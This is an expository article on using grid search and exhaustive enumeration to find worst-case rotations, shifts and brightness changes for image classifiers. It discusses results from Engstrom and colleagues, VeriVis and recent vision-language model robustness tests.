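# Grid search for worst-case image transformations, and the failures it misses

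## What a grid search over image transformations measures

An image classifier, usually a neural network, scores an image for each class on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring class. A grid search over image transformations tests whether that answer stays correct when the image changes slightly, for instance through a rotation, a shift or a change of brightness. The tester picks regularly spaced settings for the change, applies each one to the image, runs the classifier on every result, and counts the image as a failure if the classifier gets any of them wrong. The method is simple and needs no access to the classifier's internals. Researchers disagree about how close the worst setting on the grid comes to the worst possible setting.

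Most research on fooling classifiers has studied attackers who adjust every pixel separately by an amount too small to see. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies rotations and shifts instead, partly because these happen in ordinary photography without any attacker. One of its test cases is the running example here. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes. The tester may rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, in either direction. The horizontal shift δu, the vertical shift δv and the angle θ describe any such change. The set of allowed triples (δu, δv, θ) is the *parameter space*, here a box measuring 6 pixels by 6 pixels by 60 degrees. The worst case is the triple in that box at which the classifier does worst.

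If (u, v) is the position of a pixel measured from the centre of the image, the transformation moves it to a new position (u′, v′). The first two columns of the matrix turn the point and the third adds the shift:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & \delta u \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & \delta v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

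Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted images with the image-warping module from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015). The module accepts any 2×3 matrix, so it has six free numbers and can also scale or skew an image. Rotation plus shift needs only three.

### From positions to pixel values

The matrix moves points, but an image is a table of brightness values at whole-number positions, and a rotated point almost never lands on one. The *renderer*, the code that turns an image and a parameter value into a new image, therefore has to estimate brightness between those positions.

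It does so by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image the code undoes the transformation, finds the place in the original where that pixel's content comes from, and reads off a value there. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write this as an interpolation function applied after the inverse transformation. Take a rotation of 30 degrees followed by a shift of 3 pixels to the right, and consider the new pixel at (11, 5). Undoing the shift gives (8, 5), and turning back by 30 degrees gives roughly (9.4, 0.3). Suppose the original has these brightness values around that spot, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white:

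| | u = 9 | u = 10 | u = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| v = 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Nearest-neighbour interpolation rounds (9.4, 0.3) to (9, 0) and copies the value 100. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels and gives more weight to the closer ones:

$$0.6\cdot0.7\cdot100 + 0.4\cdot0.7\cdot200 + 0.6\cdot0.3\cdot60 + 0.4\cdot0.3\cdot20 = 111.2.$$

The two methods behave very differently as the parameters vary. If the source position slides to the right while v stays at 0.3, the new pixel takes these values:

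| Source position u | 9.40 | 9.49 | 9.51 | 9.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Bilinear | 111.2 | 116.4 | 117.6 | 122.8 |

Under nearest-neighbour rendering, the pixel's value stays constant and then jumps by 100 levels. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the constant stretches with a three-by-three-pixel image. As the image turns, the pixel just right of the centre moves along a circle, but its rounded position stays the same until the angle reaches 30 degrees, when its height passes the halfway point to the next row. Infinitely many angles therefore produce a finite number of different images.

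With bilinear rendering, a pixel's value changes continuously as the source position moves, but its slope changes abruptly at corners. In the patch above, the value rises by 58 levels per pixel until it reaches 146 at u = 10, then falls by 84 levels per pixel because the interpolation switches to a new pair of columns. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that these corners affect the classifier's decision as well as single pixels, because the effect of a joint rotation and shift need not equal the sum of the two separate effects, even for very small movements. They tested this on 256 photographs with 16,384 transformed versions. Forecasts of whether the classifier's answer would change were wrong 11.97% of the time when based on the sum of the separate responses, and 10.23% of the time when based on the joint movement. The difference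 is modest, but it is a reason to search combinations of angle and shift rather than each one separately.

Over a wider range, a single pixel's value can change quite irregularly. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera swings sideways by 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey.

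The tester chooses the renderer, and can easily do so without noticing. The *rotate* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses nearest-neighbour interpolation by default, whereas Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear. Two testers with identical grids can therefore give the classifier different images. The tester also chooses the padding, which fills the corners that a rotation leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues used black in their main experiments and a mirror image of the border in others. A network trained with one kind of padding lost a good deal of accuracy when they tested it with the other. If the code also rounds its results to whole brightness levels, small jumps return even under bilinear interpolation. A claim about robustness to rotation therefore applies to a classifier with a particular renderer.

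### The margin as a function of the parameters

To speak of a worst case one needs a number that says how well the classifier is doing at each setting. The usual choice is the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for cat, 3.3 for dog and less for everything else, the margin is 0.8. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, write it as a function of the parameters:

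$$m(\kappa) = F_y(T_\kappa(x)) - \max_{k \neq y} F_k(T_\kappa(x)).$$

Here x is the image, y its correct class, κ the triple (δu, δv, θ), T the renderer and F the list of scores. The image contains 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), but it and the network stay fixed, so m is a function of only the three variables in κ. The classifier is robust on x if the lowest value of m over the entire parameter space is above zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same rule with a separate margin against each wrong class, all of which must stay positive, while the formula above keeps only the smallest margin.

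How fast the margin m can fall between two settings is limited by its *Lipschitz constant*, which bounds how much a function can change per unit change of its input. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 per degree and is 2 at an angle of 10 degrees, it is at least 1.5 at 11 degrees. Wang and colleagues proved that bilinear rendering changes at a bounded rate in each parameter. Nearest-neighbour rendering has no such bound, because an arbitrarily small rotation can change a pixel by 100 levels.

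### The grid of 775 points

Engstrom and colleagues used 5 equally spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same grid in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They defined *grid accuracy* as the share of test images that a classifier gets right under all 775 combinations. In the running example, the grid is laid out as follows.

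| Parameter | Range | Values | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | −3 to 3 pixels | 5 | 1.5 pixels |
| Vertical shift | −3 to 3 pixels | 5 | 1.5 pixels |
| Angle | −30 to 30 degrees | 31 | 2 degrees |

Because each count is odd, the grid includes the untouched image, so grid accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The grid's shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, which leaves out plain shifts of one or two pixels. This matters because, under bilinear rendering, a shift of 1.5 pixels with no rotation averages neighbouring pixels and slightly blurs the image, whereas a whole-pixel shift leaves it sharp.

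An angular step of 2 degrees also barely moves pixels near the centre of an image but moves those farther out more. A corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image is about 22 pixels from the centre and moves roughly three quarters of a pixel from one grid angle to the next. For the much larger photographs in ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues kept the same 775 combinations, with images 299 pixels wide and shifts of up to 24 pixels. Neighbouring shifts are then 12 pixels apart, and a corner moves about 7 pixels per angular step. The number of grid points alone is therefore a poor measure of how finely a test covers the possible images.

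The computation is manageable. Each image needs 775 runs of the classifier, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 need 7.75 million, and the runs do not depend on one another. But each added parameter multiplies the size of the grid by the number of values tried for it. Trying ten values for each of the six numbers that fix a camera's position and direction produces a million images. Grid search is infeasible for an attacker who may alter each pixel separately. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each could take only two values, the number of combinations would have 925 digits. Pei and colleagues make the same point with handwritten digits, where a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256 to the power 784 possible versions.

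To find worst-case pixel-by-pixel changes, researchers instead compute the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, and follow it step by step. This works badly for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error over the parameter space and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, and their grid search fooled far more images than the gradient search did. They also found that the angles that fool a classifier on an individual photograph fall in scattered ranges rather than one continuous range. This scattering explains why grid search does better than gradient search, but it also means that a grid can miss failures, since a range narrower than the grid spacing can fit between two grid points.

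### An upper bound and a lower bound

If a network fails at even one grid point, it is not robust on that image. Yang and colleagues give an example of an image that a standard network classifies correctly at most rotations on the grid but calls an airplane at one of them. Anyone with the same code can render that picture again and check the answer. Passing at all 775 points is much weaker evidence of robustness, because it shows only that the classifier is right on those 775 pictures and leaves the rest of the box untested. An *off-grid failure* is a failure at a setting between grid points, on an image that passes at all of them.

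Over a whole test set this asymmetry turns into an inequality. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier gets right at every setting in the parameter space. Every image that counts towards it also passes the grid, so grid accuracy is at least as high. On the other side stand methods that prove an image safe at every setting at once, and the share of images for which the proof succeeds is the *certified accuracy*. Since a proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe, certified accuracy may be too low but not too high:

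$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{grid accuracy}.$$

Any search for failures, not only a grid search, gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger search gives a tighter bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for pixel attacks. A finer grid is sure to be at least as strong only if it keeps all the old points. Going from 31 angles to 61 keeps them, because the new angles fall halfway between the old ones, but going from 31 to 40 drops some, so the measured accuracy could rise.

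The order of the two bounds is also a check on the software. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) ran a strong pixel attack against its own certified networks, and accuracy under attack stayed above certified accuracy at every attack strength. If the attack had made a network misclassify an image that the certificate covered, the certificate would have been wrong.

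The gap between the bounds depends on the network and on the effort spent on each bound. *TSS* (2020) certifies classifiers statistically by adding random perturbations to the input. In one of its rotation tests, random attacks reduced accuracy to 69.2%, and the method certified 63.6% of the images. Apart from a small chance that the certification is wrong, the classifier's robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Some of the images in this 5.6-point gap may have failures that the attacks missed, and others may be safe even though the method could not certify them. In a grid search, grid accuracy minus robust accuracy is the exact share of test images whose only failures lie off the grid.

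## The view that a moderate grid is close enough to the worst case

Whether those off-grid failures matter depends on how common they are. Engstrom and colleagues treated them as negligible. They argued that the parameter space is small enough to cover fairly densely with a practical amount of computation. They also relied on an empirical result, the number of failures that the grid found and other attacks missed.

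They ran the same attacks on three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (grey handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They used classifiers that were ordinary for the time. The one for MNIST was a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image, and those for the other two datasets were versions of ResNet, a popular family of deeper convolutional networks. On all three datasets, the attacks rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks still classified correctly under each attack.

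| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid of 775 points | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

The digit network looked almost unaffected by a single random rotation and shift, but it failed on about three in four digits under the grid. The gradient search has full access to the network's internals, yet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet its 200 steps from a random start did about as much damage as one random draw. Ten random draws, which need only the classifier's answers, did far more. The gap between the gradient search and the grid was widest on a digit network that the researchers had trained to resist pixel-by-pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 81.23% under the gradient search and 1.20% under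 the grid.

Much of the damage comes from combining rotations and shifts. On MNIST, the model still classified 89.80% of the digits correctly under the grid's shifts alone and 70.98% under its rotations alone. So at most 39% of the digits failed at least one of these separate tests, but 74% failed the joint grid. At least a third of all the digits therefore fail only when a rotation and a shift occur together.

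A rotation or shift can push part of the object out of the frame, which could account for some of the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border before transforming the images, so that the whole picture stayed in view. Networks trained on the bordered images still fell to 6.55% accuracy under the grid on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

### Why a gradient search stalls

The gradient search failed unexpectedly, since the same method reliably finds near-worst cases for pixel attacks. It failed mainly because a gradient search stops at the first peak it reaches, and Engstrom and colleagues found many low peaks when they plotted the classifier's error. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope is too close to zero to guide the search.

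The search had enough steps to reach a better point. Yang and colleagues, who reused the step sizes, report them as 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels. Two hundred such steps in one direction cover 60 degrees and 6 pixels, the full width of the parameter space.

Suppose an image is misclassified only when rotated between 17 and 21 degrees, but the error also has a low peak at 7 degrees, where the answer is still right. A gradient search that starts at 4 degrees climbs to 7 and stays there. A grid with a spacing of 2 degrees still tries 18 and 20. It doesn't have to include the angle with the highest error, because any setting with a negative margin counts as a failure. A fairly coarse grid can therefore do well on an image that fails over a wide range of angles.

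The results for random draws suggest that many images are like this, though by no means all. One random draw makes the standard CIFAR-10 network fail 39% of the time. If every image were equally fragile, ten independent draws would leave fewer than 1% of the images correct:

$$0.6093^{10} \approx 0.007.$$

The actual figure was 20.13%, so some images must fail at a large share of settings and others at very few. Engstrom and colleagues found the same unevenness when they counted the failing grid points for each image. Most images had few, while a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of the grid or more. If an image fails at a fifth of all settings, ten random draws will find a failure about eight times in nine. The grid's extra evaluations are therefore useful mainly for images with few failing settings, which are also the images where the grid is most likely to miss a failure.

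### The grid as ground truth

Engstrom and colleagues call exhaustive enumeration the "ground truth", and they judged the gradient search by how far it fell short of the grid. They had some reason to do this, because they could try every point on the grid and no other attack they ran found as many failures. But the enumeration is exhaustive only over those 775 points. Extending the result to the whole parameter space assumes that the regions where a classifier fails are large compared with the grid's spacing.

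In the running example, the grid divides the parameter space into 4 × 4 × 30 = 480 cells, each measuring 1.5 pixels by 1.5 pixels by 2 degrees. Any failing region that contains a block of this size, lined up with the axes, must also contain a grid point. Such a block fills about 0.2% of the parameter space, and 775 random draws would miss it about one time in five, so regular spacing has an advantage over random sampling. The grid can still miss thin regions, such as one that is less than 2 degrees wide but stretches across every allowed shift.

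How much the grid's missed failures matter depends on the classifier. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, true robust accuracy is between 0 and 2.80%, so the grid is off by at most 2.80 points, and a finer search would still show that the network is fragile. The main claim of *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, that ordinary networks are fragile, needs only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which the grid provides.

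The view is weaker for networks with high grid accuracy. A grid is too slow to run inside training, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten randomly drawn transformations instead, which raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.17%. It reached 81.52% when they also trained with a somewhat wider range of movements and had the network vote over several randomly transformed copies of each image. Mathematically, these figures are only upper bounds on the networks' true robust accuracy. Ten random draws are certainly too few to estimate the worst case. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with random rotations and shifts, they left 79.9% accuracy, while the grid left 58.9%. The best evidence that the grid's 775 points come closer is a check by Yang and colleagues, who found only minor further reductions in accuracy with about ten times as many points.

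Comparisons between training methods are more reliable than the absolute figures if the grid overstates each network's robustness by a similar amount. On ImageNet, adding random rotations and shifts to the training images lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points and raised grid accuracy only from 31.42% to 32.90%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised it to 52.76% without lowering ordinary accuracy. To reverse the difference between the two methods, the grid would have to overstate the second network's robustness by about 20 points more than the first's.

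### From one experiment to a standard test

The grid came into wider use as a way to rank methods. Yang and colleagues applied the same 775 points to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Ordinary training gave 92.11% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images and 9.52% under the grid. On SVHN the figures were 95.48% and 18.85%.

They also tested networks with symmetry built into the architecture. One that treats quarter turns, mirror images and shifts consistently by construction scored only 16.85% on CIFAR-10, though one might expect it to cope with a rotation of 30 degrees. Another specialised design scored 13.15% on SVHN, below the ordinary network. Training an ordinary network with a penalty for changing its output when the image moves worked much better, raising grid accuracy to 78.93% on CIFAR-10 and 92.71% on SVHN. These last two figures are probably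 slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using grid accuracy on the test images.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) then applied the test to a new kind of network, the vision transformer, in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, so even a shift smaller than a patch changes the contents of every patch. They wanted to know whether this made transformers more fragile than ResNets. They used shifts from −16 to 16 pixels, to span the largest patch of 32 pixels, and tried nine values in each direction instead of five. With 31 angles, this makes 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 combinations, which they ran on 1,000 ImageNet images.

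Transformers and ResNets both proved vulnerable. Transformers with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as ResNets of similar size, while those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move an accuracy figure by about three points either way, so the test is precise enough to detect a large effect of patch size but not a small difference between two networks.

The grid is also less dense than its 2,511 points suggest, because the points added since the earlier ImageNet test make only the shifts finer. Most of the networks took images 384 pixels wide, on which neighbouring shifts are 4 pixels apart, compared with 12 in the earlier test. The angles are still 2 degrees apart, and at that image size one step moves a corner pixel by more than 9 pixels.

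These choices make it hard to compare figures from different papers. Engstrom and colleagues shift ImageNet images by up to 8% of their width, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues by up to about 4%. The smaller range in the second test makes it easier to pass, but its extra grid points make it harder, and the published numbers don't show which effect is larger. Even results from the same grid are not interchangeable. The standard CIFAR-10 networks that scored 2.80% and 9.52% were tested on the same 775 combinations but differed in architecture and training.

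### Results on recent models

No one appears to have published the joint rotation-and-shift test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent tests vary one kind of movement at a time, and several measure something other than grid accuracy.

For image classifiers, the closest test uses a grid of shifts without rotation. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) moved ImageNet pictures by up to 6 whole pixels in each direction, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The shifts were cyclic, so whatever left the picture on one side reappeared on the other. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. Michaeli and Soudry then rebuilt the network so that shifting the image shifts its internal features by the same amount and barely affects its final answer. The rebuilt network's accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but training it took 487 hours instead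 of 69.

They also tested a version built to ignore whole-pixel shifts exactly, and its results are evidence against relying on a single grid. Its accuracy stayed at 81.3% on the whole-pixel grid but fell to 78.2% on a second grid, with half-pixel steps and shifts of up to 3 pixels. At least 3.1% of the test images were therefore classified correctly at all 169 whole-pixel shifts but misclassified at a half-pixel setting within the same range. This is an extreme case, because the network was designed to ignore exactly the shifts on the first grid. The ordinary XCiT-Small scored almost the same on both grids, 70.9% and 71.3%.

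Training on huge image collections had not removed the problem by 2024. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by cropping a 224-by-224-pixel picture from a larger one and moving the crop by whole pixels. DINOv2, a vision model trained on a very large image collection, kept the same answer for 93.45% of images under the worst one-pixel shift and for 84.16% when the shift size was nine pixels. With random shifts of that size, it kept its answer 95.87% of the time, so the average again hides most of the failures. OpenCLIP, another model of this kind, kept its answer for only 65.25% of images in the worst nine-pixel case. These percentages measure consistency and can't be compared with grid accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would score 100%.

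Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are even harder to place on the same scale. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether they recognise characters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, recognised 4.81% of rotated letters in Times New Roman and 18.46% of rotated characters from Omniglot, which covers many alphabets. Closed models did better but still failed. These figures are averages over the angles, so accuracy at the worst angle for each character could only be lower.

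*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 133 settings of blur, noise, rotation and other changes. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, each of the nine models in the main comparison lost between 26 and 34 percentage points at its most harmful setting. Grid accuracy counts a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly at every setting, so it can't be higher than accuracy at the worst one. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of the questions correctly on clean images and lost 29.4 points at its worst setting, so its grid accuracy was at most 61.3%. However, the largest drops came mainly from resampling and elastic warping, so the upper limit for rotations and shifts alone may be much higher.

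Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, did look for the worst case for each question, but they tried only eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels and two rotations, 30 degrees in each direction. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 19% of questions under the shifts and 15% under the rotations. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 17% and 16%. Newer models have since replaced both, and some of the changes under rotation may be legitimate, since many questions in the test ask about directions or positions in the picture.

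Each of the two rotations changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers on average, and 15% changed under at least one of them. The two angles therefore affected almost entirely different questions, and a tester who tried only one would have missed about half of these failures. Angles in between would probably have added more.

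## The view that every distinct transformed image can be enumerated

Pei and colleagues argued in 2017 that a test can account for every setting between grid points, because whole-number pixel positions and brightness values allow only a finite number of different pictures. A tester who finds one setting for each picture and runs the classifier on all of them has covered every angle in the range. The test then misses no failures between grid points and measures robust accuracy exactly, rather than giving only an upper bound.

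Their tool, VeriVis, needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose internals are secret. The number of runs depends on the transformation and the image size, and a bigger network makes each run slower but doesn't add runs. For a classifier, VeriVis checks that the top prediction on every transformed image matches the prediction on the original. An image that the classifier mislabels the same way every time therefore passes, though it would count as an error in a measurement of grid accuracy.

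### Critical parameter values

Pei and colleagues call the settings that need testing *critical parameter values*. These form a finite list c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ such that any setting c between two neighbours on the list gives a picture that one of those neighbours already gives:

$$T(I;c) = T(I;c_i)\quad\text{or}\quad T(I;c) = T(I;c_{i+1}).$$

Here I is the original image and T is the renderer. VeriVis finds the list by splitting a transformation into two parts, where each pixel goes and how its value changes. A brightness change affects only the values, while a rotation with nearest-neighbour rendering affects only the positions. For each pixel, the algorithm finds every position and every value the pixel can reach within the allowed range, and solves for a setting that produces each one. It then merges and sorts the settings for all the pixels.

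The algorithm as printed can miss some of the distinct pictures. A pixel usually keeps the same rounded position over a range of settings, and the algorithm tests one setting chosen at random from that range. Suppose one pixel's rounded position changes at 2 and 6 degrees and another's changes at 4 degrees. There are then four different pictures between 0 and 8 degrees. The algorithm could choose 1, 3 and 7 degrees for the first pixel and 3 and 7 for the second, leaving no test between 4 and 6 degrees. A safer method collects the settings where any pixel's position changes, sorts them and tests a setting inside every gap. Pei and colleagues do calculate these settings for rotation.

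### Brightness needs at most 511 tests

A brightness change adds the same amount c to every pixel and cuts off the result at 0 and 255. If c is 0.3, a pixel at level 100 goes to 100.3 and rounds back to 100. Every pixel starts at a whole number, so they all round the same way, and the picture changes only when c passes a halfway point between whole numbers. Whole-number values of c therefore produce every picture that a brightness change can. The picture is all black at −255 and all white at 255, so there are 511 values to test, fewer than the 775 points of the usual rotation-and-shift grid.

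Most pictures need fewer shifts. If the darkest pixel is at level 30 and the brightest at 220, every shift of −220 or below makes the whole picture black, and every shift of 225 or above makes it white, so there are only 446 different results. This count doesn't depend on the size of the picture.

Even here the result depends on the rounding rule. Some software rounds halves to the nearest even number. At c = 0.5, it raises a pixel from 101 to 102 but leaves one at 100 unchanged, and no whole-number change produces that image. A tester who allows c = 0.5 has to add that image to the list.

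### The angles at which a rotating pixel jumps

Consider the pixel at (10, 0), ten places to the right of the centre, in an image whose centre falls on a pixel. At angle θ it has moved to (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ). Its rounded position changes whenever this path crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The first crossing comes when the height reaches 0.5:

$$10\sin\theta = 0.5, \qquad \theta = \arcsin(0.05) \approx 2.87^\circ.$$

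The same calculation gives every crossing up to 30 degrees.

| Angle | Line crossed | New rounded position |
|---|---|---|
| 2.87° | height 0.5 | (10, 1) |
| 8.63° | height 1.5 | (10, 2) |
| 14.48° | height 2.5 | (10, 3) |
| 18.19° | horizontal position 9.5 | (9, 3) |
| 20.49° | height 3.5 | (9, 4) |
| 26.74° | height 4.5 | (9, 5) |

For a general pixel (i, j) in the upper right quarter of the image, the distance from the centre is r = √(i² + j²) and the starting direction is arcsin(j/r). The pixel reaches the height h + ½ after turning by

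$$\theta = \arcsin\frac{h+\tfrac12}{r} - \arcsin\frac{j}{r}.$$

Replacing the first arcsine with an arccosine gives the crossings of vertical lines. Fredriksson, Navarro and Ukkonen use the same formula in *Sequential and Indexed Two-Dimensional Combinatorial Template Matching Allowing Rotations* to find a rotated pattern inside a larger picture.

Pei and colleagues instead calculate the angle between the starting point (i, j) and the crossing point (i′, j′). The standard formula has ii′ + jj′ inside an arccosine, but their printed formula has ij + i′j′. For the pixel at (10, 0), the printed formula puts the first crossing at 87.14 degrees instead of 2.87. This appears to be a typo, because the numbers of angles they report fit the correct geometry.

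Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, call these jump angles hinge angles and count twice as many different rotations as hinge angles, because each hinge has its own rotation and so does each gap between two hinges. A list of the angles is therefore not a full list of the pictures. At the first hinge of (10, 0), that pixel is at height 0.5, which rounds up to 1, while the opposite pixel, (−10, 0), is at height −0.5, which rounds up to 0. Only the first pixel has jumped at this angle. Just before it neither has, and just after it both have.

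Testing only the hinge angles would therefore cover this half-finished picture but miss the two on either side. Tiny arithmetic errors also determine which way a tie rounds, so the computer may render a picture at a hinge that differs from the theoretical one. Testing an angle in the middle of each gap avoids this problem for every angle except the hinges.

### How many rotations there are

A pixel at distance r from the centre crosses about 8r of these halfway lines in a full turn. An image with N pixels along each side has N² pixels at distances of up to about 0.7N, so the number of jumps grows like N³. Amir, Butman and colleagues proved in *Two-dimensional pattern matching with rotations* that the number of different rotated patterns also grows like N³, by establishing both an upper and a lower bound. Fredriksson and colleagues explain that the lower bound is harder to prove because it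 requires showing that enough of the jumps happen at different angles.

Pei and colleagues give a looser estimate, that the number of rotations grows at most like n², where n is the total number of pixels. A square image has n = N² pixels, so this is N⁴. Their argument lets each pixel reach every position in the image, although a rotating pixel stays on its circle. The table shows their growth rates and the largest number of critical values they list for two common image sizes.

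| Transformation | Range | Growth with n | 224 × 224 | 299 × 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | constant | 200 | 200 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | constant | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels each way | n | 400 | 400 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | n² | 95,496 | 225,552 |
| Scaling | factor of 0.99 to 1.01 | n² | 244,036 | 788,544 |
| Shear (slanting) | −0.01 to 0.01 | n³ | 250,000 | 810,000 |

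The brightness and shift counts are slightly too low. There are 201 whole brightness levels from −100 to 100, and 21 × 21 = 441 whole-pixel shifts. The software seems to have left out one end of each range, but an exact method must include every value.

The rotation counts support the N³ rate. Pei and colleagues list 8,370 angles for images 100 pixels wide and 95,496 for images 224 pixels wide, an increase by a factor of 11.4. Growth proportional to N³ would give a factor of 11.2, and growth proportional to N⁴ would give 25.2. Their introduction gives 95,496 as the count for a 299-pixel image, but the N³ pattern shows that the table's width of 224 pixels is correct.

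The size of the figure also makes sense. In a 224-pixel image, the average pixel is about 86 pixels from the centre, so it crosses about 7.6 lines in a 4-degree turn. The image's 50,176 pixels therefore make about 382,000 crossings. Pixels a quarter turn apart jump at the same angles, so there are about 96,000 different angles.

At 224 pixels, the average gap between critical angles is about 0.00004 degrees. The usual grid moves in steps of 2 degrees, so each step skips nearly 48,000 different images. Most of these are almost identical to their neighbours, since crossing a critical angle typically moves only four of the 50,176 pixels. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a grid misses, but it does show how much work a complete search takes if the tester assumes nothing about the classifier.

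That work is manageable for small pictures when only one parameter varies. By the same estimate, a CIFAR-10 picture has about 4,200 different rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, five to six times as many as the grid's 775 points.

### What VeriVis verified

Pei and colleagues measured the share of verified images for MobileNet, a compact classifier, on the 100,000 ImageNet test images. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on these images was 70.7%.

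| Transformation | Settings to test | Images verified |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion (spreads dark areas) | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation (spreads bright areas) | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

The average is 31.7%, the figure in the paper's summary. These results are exact, but they hardly test the idea behind VeriVis, because each transformation has only a few settings and none requires searching a continuous range. Reflection has three settings, and the other three transformations depend on the size of a square window, which is always a whole number. Some of the failures are unsurprising, because one of the reflections amounts to turning the picture upside down.

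For rotation, Pei and colleagues report the number of failing angles on only ten images for each network. Within 2 degrees of upright, the classifier VGG-19 changed its answer at an average of 25,308 of the 95,496 angles, and ResNet-50 at 9,758. These averages don't show how many of the ten images had any failures. VGG-19's average could come from failures at nearly every angle on three images and none on the other seven, or from failures at about a quarter of the angles on all ten.

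Failures also became more common farther from upright. For a network that steers a car, widening the range of rotation from 2 to 3 degrees increased the number of angles by only about half, but raised the average number of failing angles from 1,361 to 3,573.

Pei and colleagues also compared enumeration with a gradient search on brightness, and enumeration found up to 64.8 times as many failures. The ratio compares numbers of failing settings, so it doesn't show how many fragile images the gradient search missed.

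Cost limits enumeration even when a transformation has only one parameter. The commercial image-recognition services that Pei and colleagues tested charged about a tenth of a cent per image. Testing one 224-pixel photograph at every distinct rotation within 2 degrees would have cost about $95, and the researchers left rotation out of those tests.

When the list is short, enumeration has an advantage over a mathematical proof about the network, because it runs the actual program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network for handwritten digits that was modified to detect which kind of arithmetic the computer was using. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Leading verification tools are supposed to cover everything a network can do, but they missed some of the ways such networks could behave once deployed. Enumeration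 on the deployed system would expose the failures, but a tester who enumerated on a 64-bit machine and then deployed the network on a 32-bit one would miss them.

### Combined movements

For combined transformations, Pei and colleagues find the critical values of each transformation separately and then test every pairing. On smoothing, brightness and shifts, they found more failures than the product of the separate failure counts. This is further evidence that testing one transformation at a time is not enough.

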